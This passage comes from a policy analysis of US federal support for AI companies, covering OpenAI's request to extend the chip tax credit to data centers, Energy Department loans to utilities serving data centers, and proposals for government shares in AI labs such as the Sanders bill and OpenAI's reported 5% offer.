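| Government's expected cost | $3.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

Either way, the developer saves about $400 million a year compared with no support. The government's expected cost is more than four times as high with the credit, partly because the budget leaves out the premium private lenders charge for risk. That premium would total about $3.2 billion over ten years, close to the cost of the credit.

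With the credit, the government would owe nothing more if the data center later failed. It would also have less financial reason to oppose a pause. If a pause led a developer to cancel a $10 billion project before construction, the Treasury would keep the $3.5 billion. If the project had already been built with guaranteed debt, the same pause could cost the government up to $4 billion.

A company can claim the AMIC even if it makes no profit, because the law lets it treat the credit as a tax payment and get back in cash any amount above the tax it owes, as PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D* explains. This would matter to OpenAI, which is losing a lot of money. But the credit goes to whoever owns the qualifying property, often one of OpenAI's partners, so OpenAI might benefit only through lower rent.

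Lehane wrote in the October letter that planned investment in the first six Stargate sites was more than $400 billion over three years. If $400 billion qualified, the credit would cost $140 billion, over three times the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in direct funding. This is an upper limit for those sites, since Congress could exclude land, power equipment or projects already under way.

The industry-wide cost could be higher, because OpenAI asked for the credit to cover AI data centers in general and the law firm Pillsbury notes that it has no overall cap. If half of the $77.3 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost $13.5 billion for that quarter.

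### Does the letter contradict Altman's denial?

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) brought the letter to public attention on November 7, the day after Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. Critics soon accused him of denying a request his company had just made in writing. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* made the milder charge that he rejected guarantees while OpenAI lobbied for broader subsidies.

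The milder charge is correct, but the October letter does not support the stronger one. In the letter, OpenAI asked for a tax credit, which is not a guarantee, and the guarantees it requested were for manufacturers.

The letter undercuts the reasoning behind Altman's denial. He said that helping chip factories was different from guaranteeing "private-benefit datacenter buildouts", as quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide*. But Lehane had asked for data centers to get the same 35% tax credit as chip factories. If data centers mainly benefit their owners, that is also a reason not to give them the credit.

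The September blueprint is a bigger problem for Altman. In the same post, he wrote that "the one area where we have discussed loan guarantees" was support for US chip factories, according to Dataconomy. Two months earlier, OpenAI had publicly supported guarantees for AI companies that buy chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI data center. The proposal was also meant to help factories by assuring them of customers, but the guaranteed loans would go to the buyers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI does not want guarantees for its data centers. Park's loan facility adds to the difficulty because it would have made the government a lender to data centers, and a lender bears the same risk of default as a guarantor.

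Altman's best defense is that OpenAI had changed its position. Lehane left both the loan facility and the guarantees for chip buyers out of the October letter, and Altman said the company had not formally applied for any financing, The Star reported. But he did not say that OpenAI had dropped an earlier proposal, and Friar described something very close to it the day before his post. His denial was misleading about what OpenAI had asked for that year, though it may have been accurate about what the company was seeking that week.

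### What became of the requests

OpenAI got the depreciation rule it wanted within two months, when the tax law of July 4, 2025 included 100% bonus depreciation. OpenAI probably had little to do with the rule's passage, since it covers most business equipment and many other industries wanted it. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* proposes that Congress repeal the rule for data center equipment.

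It is also worth much less than the AMIC. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting $10 billion at once saves $2.1 billion in the first year, but the company gives up deductions it would have taken later. The credit would provide $3.5 billion on top of ordinary deductions, or somewhat less if the law reduced those deductions to account for the credit.

The requests on permits and transmission also made progress. By early December 2026, President Trump had signed BAAJA, a law on permits and power lines for AI infrastructure. It requires data centers to pay for grid upgrades, but on December 3 the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt some data centers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*. The House had not yet voted on the amendment. Johnson opposes it and cites an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice, which thinks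 the exemption could cover cloud companies and services such as ChatGPT but calls the effect uncertain.

OpenAI had less success with its requests for data center financing. The Energy Department has lent money for power plants and grids, but it does not appear to have created Park's loan facility. The government has not announced guarantees for chip buyers either, which would probably need a new law. Guarantees for chip factories had a clearer legal basis, because the CHIPS Act authorized up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded at most $5.5 billion in loans, according to Pillsbury.

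Congress has not extended the AMIC to data centers, and the existing credit will not apply to factories whose construction starts after December 31, 2026. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, the senior Republican and Democrat on the tax-writing committee promised to work for an extension but mentioned only chip manufacturing. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, as Park Ji-eun (2026) of South Korea's iNews24 reported.

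The closest match to OpenAI's request is the House bill *H.R. 6055* (2025), which would extend the credit to materials used in making chips, part of the first item on Lehane's list. Another pending bill would confirm that the credit covers chip factories in space. Neither bill would extend the credit to servers or data centers.

Many members of Congress want to move in the opposite direction. Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026) announced a House bill to cut data centers' tax breaks. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, supports the chip credit but has also called for "fair contributions" from data centers. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported that restricting large data centers had strong support in both parties.

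### Should Congress extend the credit?

Chip companies mainly object to the credit's deadline. SEMI, their trade association, argues that a factory takes years to plan, permit and finance, so a credit about to expire does little for new projects. It also points out that other countries offer similar incentives. SEMI (2026) asked Congress to add chip design and materials to the credit but did not ask it to add data centers.

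Supporters credit the CHIPS Act with more than 160 announced projects worth over $825 billion. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) cites a forecast that the United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. These figures do not isolate the effect of the tax credit, because the companies also received grants, faced the threat of tariffs and saw demand for AI chips soar, and some would have built in the United States anyway.

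Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, makes a better argument for the credit, based on what happened to flat-panel displays. China made almost none in 2004, but with heavy state funding it had 72% of the LCD panel market by 2024, and Samsung and LG had left it. Gelsinger fears China will do the same with chips, and wants Congress to keep the credit through 2032. He thinks tariffs give companies a reason to build factories in the United States, and the credit lets them afford to.

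In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that Congress should let the credit expire. He calls this the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers, which benefit from the credit even though they cannot claim it. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel, 2026), he defends some tax breaks that data centers use, such as sales tax exemptions on business inputs, because they are open to businesses generally. But ending the chip credit would also raise the cost of making chips for cars, phones and weapons, so it would be an imprecise way to cut support for AI.

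The case for extending the credit to data centers is weaker than the case for renewing it for chip factories. The United States depends on foreign factories for its most advanced chips, but private money is already funding rapid data center construction in the country, so the credit would subsidize many projects that would go ahead without it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) adds that data centers already strain state and local budgets through their energy and land use.

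OpenAI's concern for newcomers has some merit, because hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply and pay for more of their construction from profits. But the hyperscalers could claim the same 35%, and they would probably receive most of the money because they build the most.

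## Federal loans for the power plants and grids behind data centers

The US government already lends heavily to companies that supply data centers with electricity. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Energy Department's loan office closed six loans with clear links to data center demand, worth up to $34.3 billion. OpenAI had suggested that the same office finance manufacturers. The borrowers are utilities and power producers, so taxpayers lose money only if a power company cannot repay. The largest borrower, Georgia Power, has agreed to supply a campus that OpenAI plans near Savannah.

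### How the loan office works

The office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, makes these loans under section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Congress added that section in 2022 for projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions, and dropped the emissions condition in July 2025. According to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*, a project can now qualify by replacing or refitting energy infrastructure that has shut down, increasing the output of working infrastructure, or supplying power that keeps the grid reliable. Congress capped the guarantees at $250 billion and set a deadline of September 30, 2028. A data center would not normally qualify, though a power plant built to serve one might.

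Applicants usually receive a conditional commitment first, an offer that becomes binding once they meet its terms. After the loan closes, the borrower draws the money in stages.

Constellation Energy's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, sets out the terms of a $1 billion loan to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The government-owned Federal Financing Bank provides the money and the Energy Department guarantees repayment, so no private bank would share the loss in a default.

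Constellation pays 0.375 percentage points more than the Treasury pays on debt of similar length. On a fully drawn loan, that margin brings in $3.75 million a year. The loan can cover at most 80% of the project's eligible costs. Constellation pays only interest until November 2055, when it owes the whole principal.

The loan is unsecured, so the government has no claim on a particular asset. But it is "full recourse", so Constellation must repay it from its other businesses if the plant fails. If the company pledges assets to other long-term lenders, it generally has to give the government equal security. It must report on the project, follow federal wage rules and avoid changes that would make the project ineligible. The loan goes into default if Constellation misses a payment or goes bankrupt, and can do so if the company defaults on other large debts. If Constellation abandons or sells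 the plant, it must repay the whole loan early, with a premium.

### Crane and Microsoft

The Crane plant is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019. Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years (Dabbs, 2025, *DOE loans Constellation $1B to reopen Three Mile Island*). The 835-megawatt plant will feed the regional grid, and the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page on Crane lists "powering data centers" among its purposes.

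If Microsoft stopped buying, Constellation could sell the power to someone else, and its shareholders would bear most of the loss from any drop in price. The Treasury would lose money only if Constellation as a whole could not repay, which seems unlikely because Constellation is the country's biggest operator of nuclear reactors. Still, the loan will probably outlast Microsoft's 20-year contract, which will end in about 2047 if the plant restarts in 2027 as planned. The principal is due eight years after that.

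The case for making the loan is weaker than the case that Constellation will repay it. Greg Beard, who runs the office, said Constellation could have paid for the $1.6 billion restart itself but the loan would make electricity cheaper, according to CNBC reporting cited by Asianet Newsable. If the plant would have reopened anyway, the loan adds no power to the grid. Constellation sells electricity at market or contract prices, so it could keep the interest savings instead of passing them on to customers.

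### The Southern Company loans

In February 2026 the office lent up to $22.4 billion to Georgia Power and $4.1 billion to Alabama Power, two utilities owned by Southern Company. It was the largest loan package in the department's history. The money will help build or upgrade more than 16 gigawatts of generation, including 5 gigawatts of new gas plants, and over 1,300 miles of power lines and other grid equipment.

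Data centers are the main reason Georgia Power is expanding, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) did not mention them and presented the package as a way to lower household bills. Two months before the announcement, state regulators had approved almost 10 gigawatts of new capacity, primarily for data centers and other large users. Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion* puts construction at $16.5 billion and the amount customers could pay over several decades at $50 billion to $60 billion. AJC (2025), the Atlanta newspaper, reported that the regulators' staff had first recommended approving only about a third of the new supply and called the rest "speculative".

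By February 2026, Southern had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts with large customers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. In July, OpenAI signed a 25-year agreement for about 3.2 gigawatts, according to Georgia Power (2026). The federal loans closed before that deal and were not made for OpenAI, though they help pay for the system that will serve the company.

Southern expects to save more than $300 million a year in interest once it has drawn the full $26.5 billion, or about 1.1 percentage points. In the earlier worked example, a guarantee saved a data center developer 4 points. Private lenders already consider a regulated utility fairly safe, so federal credit saves it less, and the government takes less risk per dollar lent.

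### Power lines and other loans

Some of the loans are not tied to a single data center customer. In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to a subsidiary of American Electric Power to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states. *Energy Department Closes Loan Guarantee to Strengthen U.S. Grid Reliability* (Department of Energy, 2025) says the project will help the country "win the AI race". *DOE finalizes $1.6B loan guarantee for transmission upgrades* (Tomich, 2025) reports that the lines serve factories and data centers in Ohio and Indiana.

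A second AEP company, AEP Texas, borrowed up to $3.26 billion in July 2026. It has agreements that support up to 41 gigawatts of potential new demand, according to Walton's *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas* (2026). In September the office lent NextEra up to $1.9 billion to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) did not name a customer, but Google had already agreed to buy most of the plant's power for 25 years.

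| Borrower | Maximum loan | Purpose | Link to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Transmission | $1.6 billion | Rebuild 5,000 miles of lines | Lines serve data centers in Ohio and Indiana |
| Constellation | $1.0 billion | Restart Crane | Microsoft, 20 years |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | Power plants and grid | Google, Meta, Microsoft and, since July, OpenAI |
| AEP Texas | $3.26 billion | Build and upgrade 2,800 miles of lines | Up to 41 gigawatts of potential new demand, not all from data centers |
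| NextEra | $1.9 billion | Restart Duane Arnold | Google, 25 years |

The $34.3 billion total overstates federal lending for AI, because homes and factories will use many of the same plants and lines. It also leaves out offers that had not closed. *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW* (Walton, 2026) describes one of these, up to $5 billion for Constellation's other reactors, as conditional.

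### Who pays if a data center stops buying power

A regulated utility builds a power plant and recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. If a data center leaves early, the utility can look for another buyer for the power. If that leaves a shortfall, regulators may let the utility raise other customers' rates to cover it. Otherwise, its shareholders bear the loss. The Treasury loses money only if the utility defaults on its federal loan.

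Contracts can make the data center pay much of the cost first. Southern's contracts with data centers run for at least 15 years and require a minimum payment even if the customer uses little power. That payment covers at least the full yearly cost of serving the customer, including new plants and lines. The customer must also post collateral in case it can't pay, and it owes a termination payment based on the years remaining if it leaves early.

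Suppose a utility builds a plant for one data center, and the plant costs $300 million a year for 30 years. The data center signs a 15-year contract with a minimum payment of $300 million a year and posts $500 million in collateral.

| What the data center does | What it pays | Most that others could have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stays but uses little power | $300 million a year | Nothing during the contract |
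| Leaves after 10 years and can pay | $1.5 billion | Nothing until year 15 |
| Goes bankrupt after 10 years | $0.5 billion from collateral | $1 billion before year 15 |
| Leaves when the contract ends | Nothing more | $4.5 billion from year 16 to year 30 |

These are upper limits, since the utility could sell the power to someone else. If it earned $200 million a year that way, the shortfall in the last row would drop to $1.5 billion. But in an AI slump, many data centers might leave at once, and the utility would have trouble finding buyers at a good price.

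Minimum payments therefore protect others well if a customer uses less power than planned. They protect less well if the customer goes bankrupt, and not at all after the contract ends, which matters because Southern's federal loans last about 30 years. OpenAI's 25-year contract covers more of that period, but OpenAI is losing money, so its collateral is especially important. The public cannot check how much OpenAI has posted because Georgia Power redacted the whole contract, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026).

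Minimum payments can also discourage speculative projects. In 2025 Ohio regulators began requiring new data centers served by AEP to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve. AEP's list of proposed data centers in the state then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A lab that has already signed a contract with minimum payments, like Southern's, would save little on electricity by pausing training.

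The staff of Georgia's utility regulator negotiated another protection before approving the OpenAI contract in August 2026. Georgia Power promised not to raise other customers' rates to make up for revenue it loses when a data center ends its contract early. But its spokesman told The Current (2026), a local news site, that the promise covered residential and small business customers, so other large customers might still have to pay. Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch objected that the agreement was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs reach ordinary customers in later rate cases.

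Protecting households this way makes the federal loan slightly riskier. Utilities are safe borrowers partly because they can usually pass their costs on to customers. If Georgia Power could not recover the cost of an unused plant, its shareholders would take the first loss, but it would also have less money to repay its lenders. A default would still be unlikely, since Georgia Power has 2.8 million customers and could raise new equity through Southern. The Treasury's risk would be serious only if many data centers left at once and regulators refused to raise rates.

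### Direct federal credit for chips and data centers

Chip factories have received federal credit directly. The Commerce Department offered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, up to $5 billion in CHIPS Act loans for its factories in Arizona. That was most of the CHIPS Act lending the department had awarded by January 2025.

Federal export and development lenders can also finance data centers abroad. In the early 2020s, the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, agreed to lend Africa Data Centres up to $300 million for ordinary data centers rather than AI campuses. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to support exports of complete AI systems, including chips, data centers and models. The agencies can use loans and guarantees, among other tools. Under this policy, the Export-Import Bank, which lends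 to foreign buyers of American goods, could finance a foreign data center's purchase of Nvidia chips. If the buyer defaulted, there would be no utility to absorb the loss before the government did. Neither lender appears to have closed an AI loan close to the size of Georgia Power's.

Defense loans are less closely tied to AI. The 2025 tax law provided money to support up to $100 billion in Pentagon loans for critical minerals and related industries. MP Materials, an early borrower, received $150 million to expand its rare earth processing. Magnets made from these metals go into motors, weapons and hard drives, so any benefit to data centers is small and indirect.

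### Solyndra and the loss record

The loan office's best-known failure is Solyndra, a California solar panel maker. In 2009 the department guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra's new factory. Competing panels became much cheaper, and by early 2011 Solyndra was running out of cash. To keep it going, the department agreed that investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before the government. The company went bankrupt that September after drawing about $528 million, and taxpayers recovered almost none of it.

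The loan for Crescent Dunes, a solar plant in Nevada, more closely resembles a loan to a single data center. The department guaranteed $737 million for the plant, whose only customer was the utility NV Energy. The plant repeatedly failed to deliver enough power, and NV Energy ended the contract in 2019. The government then settled about $425 million of remaining debt for roughly $200 million. Crane also depends on one main customer, but the government can collect from the rest of Constellation if the plant fails.

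Defenders of the office point out that by the early 2020s it had lost about $1 billion, or roughly 3% of the money it had paid out, while borrowers had paid several times as much in interest. That loss rate is low for a program that funded new technologies. However, the interest was not profit, since the government had to borrow the money it lent. The loss rate also reflects a few very large loans, especially those for the Vogtle nuclear reactors in Georgia.

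Critics answer that the government is bad at choosing companies and tends to favor politically popular projects. The Trump administration accused the Biden administration of risking taxpayers' money on renewable energy, and it canceled or restructured more than $83 billion of earlier commitments. But the AEP guarantee it closed in October 2025 had been offered under Biden. Denning (2026), in *This $26.5 Billion Power Loan Is About Elections*, similarly criticizes the Southern loans as an attempt to hold down electricity bills in a region that includes a swing state.

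The old loss rate is a poor predictor of losses on the new loans. Southern is a much stronger borrower than Solyndra was, so it is less likely to default, but its loan package is about 50 times as large, and a 3% loss on it would cost about $800 million. To cover expected losses and administrative costs, Congress added $1 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of the $250 billion the office may guarantee. That could be enough if the office keeps lending to strong utilities, but probably not if it lends to single-project companies like the one that owned Crescent Dunes.

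The public also gained little from the office's most famous success, a $465 million loan to Tesla in 2010. Tesla repaid the loan in 2013, nine years early, which ended the department's right to buy about 3 million Tesla shares at a fixed price.

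## Proposals for the US government to own shares in AI companies

Shares in AI companies, unlike the loan to Tesla, would automatically give the government part of any gains. In 2026 Sam Altman, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all supported some form of public ownership, but on different terms. Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company, with votes and board seats. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%. Trump welcomed the general idea without naming a percentage.

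### Altman's wealth fund and Trump's partnership

Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government own shares in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the story in June 2026. Companies would give the government shares voluntarily, and the returns could go to the public, perhaps as a payment to every household.

OpenAI had already published a version of the idea on April 6, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. It proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. OpenAI left open who would pay into it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory".

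On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become "a partner with the companies" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He said he expected to meet AI companies the following week.

Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, which the federal government does not have. Trump called for one in February 2025, but officials abandoned the plan amid concern about the national debt.

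The Financial Times broke the news on July 2 of OpenAI's offer to give the US government a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading US lab to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would provide about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 per American. Other labs' shares would add to that, but the payments would still be small unless the companies grew enormously.

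| Proposal | Public share | How the government gets it | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April paper | Not specified | Companies and policymakers decide | Not specified |
| Trump's June statement | Not specified | Voluntary transfer | Not specified |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Tax paid in new shares | Both |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of each leading lab | Donation | Not reported |

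### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. The bill would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each company would have to pay by issuing new shares until the government held half of every class of its stock.

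American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, which would reduce an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Giving the government a 5% stake instead would require about 5.3 new shares and leave the same investor with 9.5%.

The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. A lab that sold $10 billion of new stock would have to give the fund a matching $10 billion. The tax would not apply to borrowing, so the bill would give AI companies a reason to rely even more on debt.

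A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions but would need other shareholders' support to pass any.

The commission would also place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders described this as equal representation. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

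Sanders says the public needs the power to slow AI down, and the commission could use its votes to press a lab to pause. A joint pause might be harder, because the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates the "competitive conduct" of rival companies. Getting several labs to halt new model releases at the same time could count as that. The American Action Forum worries that directors with identical goals at every major lab would coordinate anyway.

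Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Splitting Google's AI operations from its search advertising, for example, would be a huge undertaking. The AI business would also lose the advertising profits that help pay for data centers, and lenders would probably charge it higher interest rates.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 per person. The payments would total $350 billion a year, and it is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make them. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive half. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute,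 a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he does not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time".

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

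### Which companies stayed out

No other large AI company is known to have accepted Altman's proposal. Semafor reported in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. When news of the 5% offer came out, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had not discussed the idea with the White House.

Anthropic has not clearly rejected a federal stake. Its policy proposals had mentioned sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a federal stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that this denial comes from an unnamed source and that Anthropic declined to comment.

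The talks made little visible progress after July. Trump's planned meeting with executives had not taken place by mid-June, and the Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details as of July. At the start of November, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) still described federal stakes as something Trump was considering. The administration does not appear to have reached an agreement with any frontier lab by early December.

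It is also unclear how the government could legally acquire the shares. OpenAI's offer might need an act of Congress, and the labs differ in their corporate structures and in what they owe existing investors. Even a voluntary gift would dilute those investors' stakes, and they could object that the company got nothing in return.

### How owning shares differs from guaranteeing debt

If a lab worth $1 trillion gave the government 5% of its shares, the government would own a stake worth $50 billion at no initial cost to the public. If the lab's value then fell by 30%, the government would lose $15 billion on paper.

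Suppose instead that the government guarantees $50 billion of the lab's debt, and that lenders would recover half of their money if the lab failed.

| What happens to the lab | Government with a donated 5% stake | Government with a $50 billion guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Its value doubles | Gains $50 billion | No change |
| Its value falls 30%, but it pays its debts | Loses $15 billion on paper | No change |
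| It fails | Loses $50 billion on paper | Loses $25 billion in cash |

In the last case, the government loses more on the stake than on the guarantee, but losing the stake only returns it to where it was before the gift, while the guarantee leaves it $25 billion poorer.

A government that guarantees an AI lab's debt loses money only if the lab defaults, but a government that owns shares gains or loses whenever the lab's value changes. This difference matters if there is a safety reason for the lab to pause. Suppose a pause would reduce the lab's value by 30% without making it default. A government with only a guarantee would lose nothing, but one with a $50 billion stake would lose $15 billion. A government that owned shares might still support the pause if it took the danger seriously, because an accident could destroy the lab's value.

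The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success because it collects 21 cents of each dollar of their taxable profit through the corporate tax. The 5% stake OpenAI offered would entitle it to about 4 cents more, while the 50% stake in Sanders's bill would add almost 40. OpenAI's offer would change the government's long-run interest much less than Sanders's bill would. But a stake has a price today, so officials would notice a fall in its value long before they noticed a fall in future tax revenue.

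The fund proposed in OpenAI's April paper would invest in many kinds of companies, so a slump at one lab would hurt it less than it would hurt Sanders's fund, which would hold shares only in AI companies. A 30% fall in the value of those shares would remove $2.1 trillion from Sanders's fund and, if the payout stayed at 5%, cut a $1,000 payment to $700.

### The Intel precedent

The federal stake in Intel is the closest example of how such ownership could work. According to Fortune (2025), Trump described his request by saying, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company." On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each.

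The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake without spending any new money. China Daily's *Intel, Trump administration reach agreement on stake investment* (2025) reported that $5.7 billion was grant money that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion also came from an existing award. The government bought the shares at a discount, since the stock closed that day at $24.80, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). At that price, the government's shares were worth $10.7 billion.

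The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. Lutnick called its shares non-voting, but according to an Intel statement quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), the government can vote and has agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. This makes the stake passive in one sense, but it also strengthens the existing directors against dissatisfied investors. Intel warned in a securities filing that the stake reduced other stockholders' voting and governance rights, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

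The government's investment in Intel has been profitable but volatile. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values the shares at about $61 billion at their peak on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. Even after that 60% fall, they were worth 2.7 times what the government had paid. But the public would get cash from these paper gains only through dividends or a sale of shares.

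The Intel deal may not have been as voluntary as it looked. Intel shareholder Richard Paisner is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over it, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents about the department's pressure on Intel to accept. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10. The outcome could affect how freely the government can seek shares from other companies.

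An AI lab might feel similar pressure. In June 2026, federal export controls led Anthropic to disable its newest models worldwide for most of the month. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, less than a week before news of its 5% offer. There is no evidence that officials demanded shares in return for approving a model, but a donation to an agency that can block a company's main product is hard to call entirely voluntary.

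Since the Intel deal, the administration has continued to exchange federal money for shares. The Cato Institute counts about 20 companies in which the government holds shares, rights to buy them or special veto powers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion in grants to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing in return for shares, as SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported.

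Buying shares in AI labs the same way would be expensive for the government. A 9.9% stake in OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation would cost $84 billion, more than nine times the price of the Intel stake. That is one reason the proposals for labs involve gifts or taxes instead of purchases.

### Does the public have a claim on AI's gains?

Sanders argues that the public should share in AI companies' profits because the companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and other work by millions of people, usually without paying them. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public something, but it does not explain why the right amount is 50%, or why only Americans should receive it when people around the world created the material.

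Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison with Alaska and Norway, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. He argues that their funds invest revenue from natural resources the governments already owned or controlled, while a government that taxed away half of a company's shares would be taking other people's property. This objection does not apply to a voluntary gift, although a gift made without existing shareholders' consent would also come at their expense.

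Supporters also expect public ownership to make AI more popular. Trump said people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. Critics question OpenAI's motives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wants to befriend Trump or win government contracts. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, dismissed a small stake as "tip money" and called for 50%, much as Sanders had.

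### Sacks's objection to nationalization

David Sacks, who had ruled out a bailout in 2025, opposed Sanders's plan in June 2026. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He argued that a government that owned AI systems could use them to conduct mass surveillance, enforce political conformity and decide who received public benefits. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of job losses, and joked that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax".

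Sacks's warning fits the Sanders bill much better than OpenAI's offer. Half of the votes and board seats would give a federal commission real influence over what models do, even though the bill tries to limit the president's control over the commission. A 5% stake on Intel's terms would give the government very little influence. The government can also gain power over AI without owning shares, as the export controls on Anthropic showed, though ownership could add to that power.

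A federal stake could also hurt AI companies' business abroad. Quartz drew a comparison with US suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Foreign customers might doubt that an AI company partly owned by the US government would protect their data from that government. A donated 5% stake would probably worry them less than a board full of federal representatives.

### Would a stake prepare a bailout?

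Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, called a federal stake in companies that lose billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description would be fair if the government bought new shares, which would give the company cash to keep operating, but not if the company donated shares to the government, since it would receive no money.

The more serious concern, raised by Senator Warren, is that a stake would give the government a reason to rescue an AI company if it later failed, and to go easy on safety regulation in the meantime. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also raised the conflict between the government's roles as shareholder and regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* noted that federal shareholdings would give the government a reason to help the companies grow.

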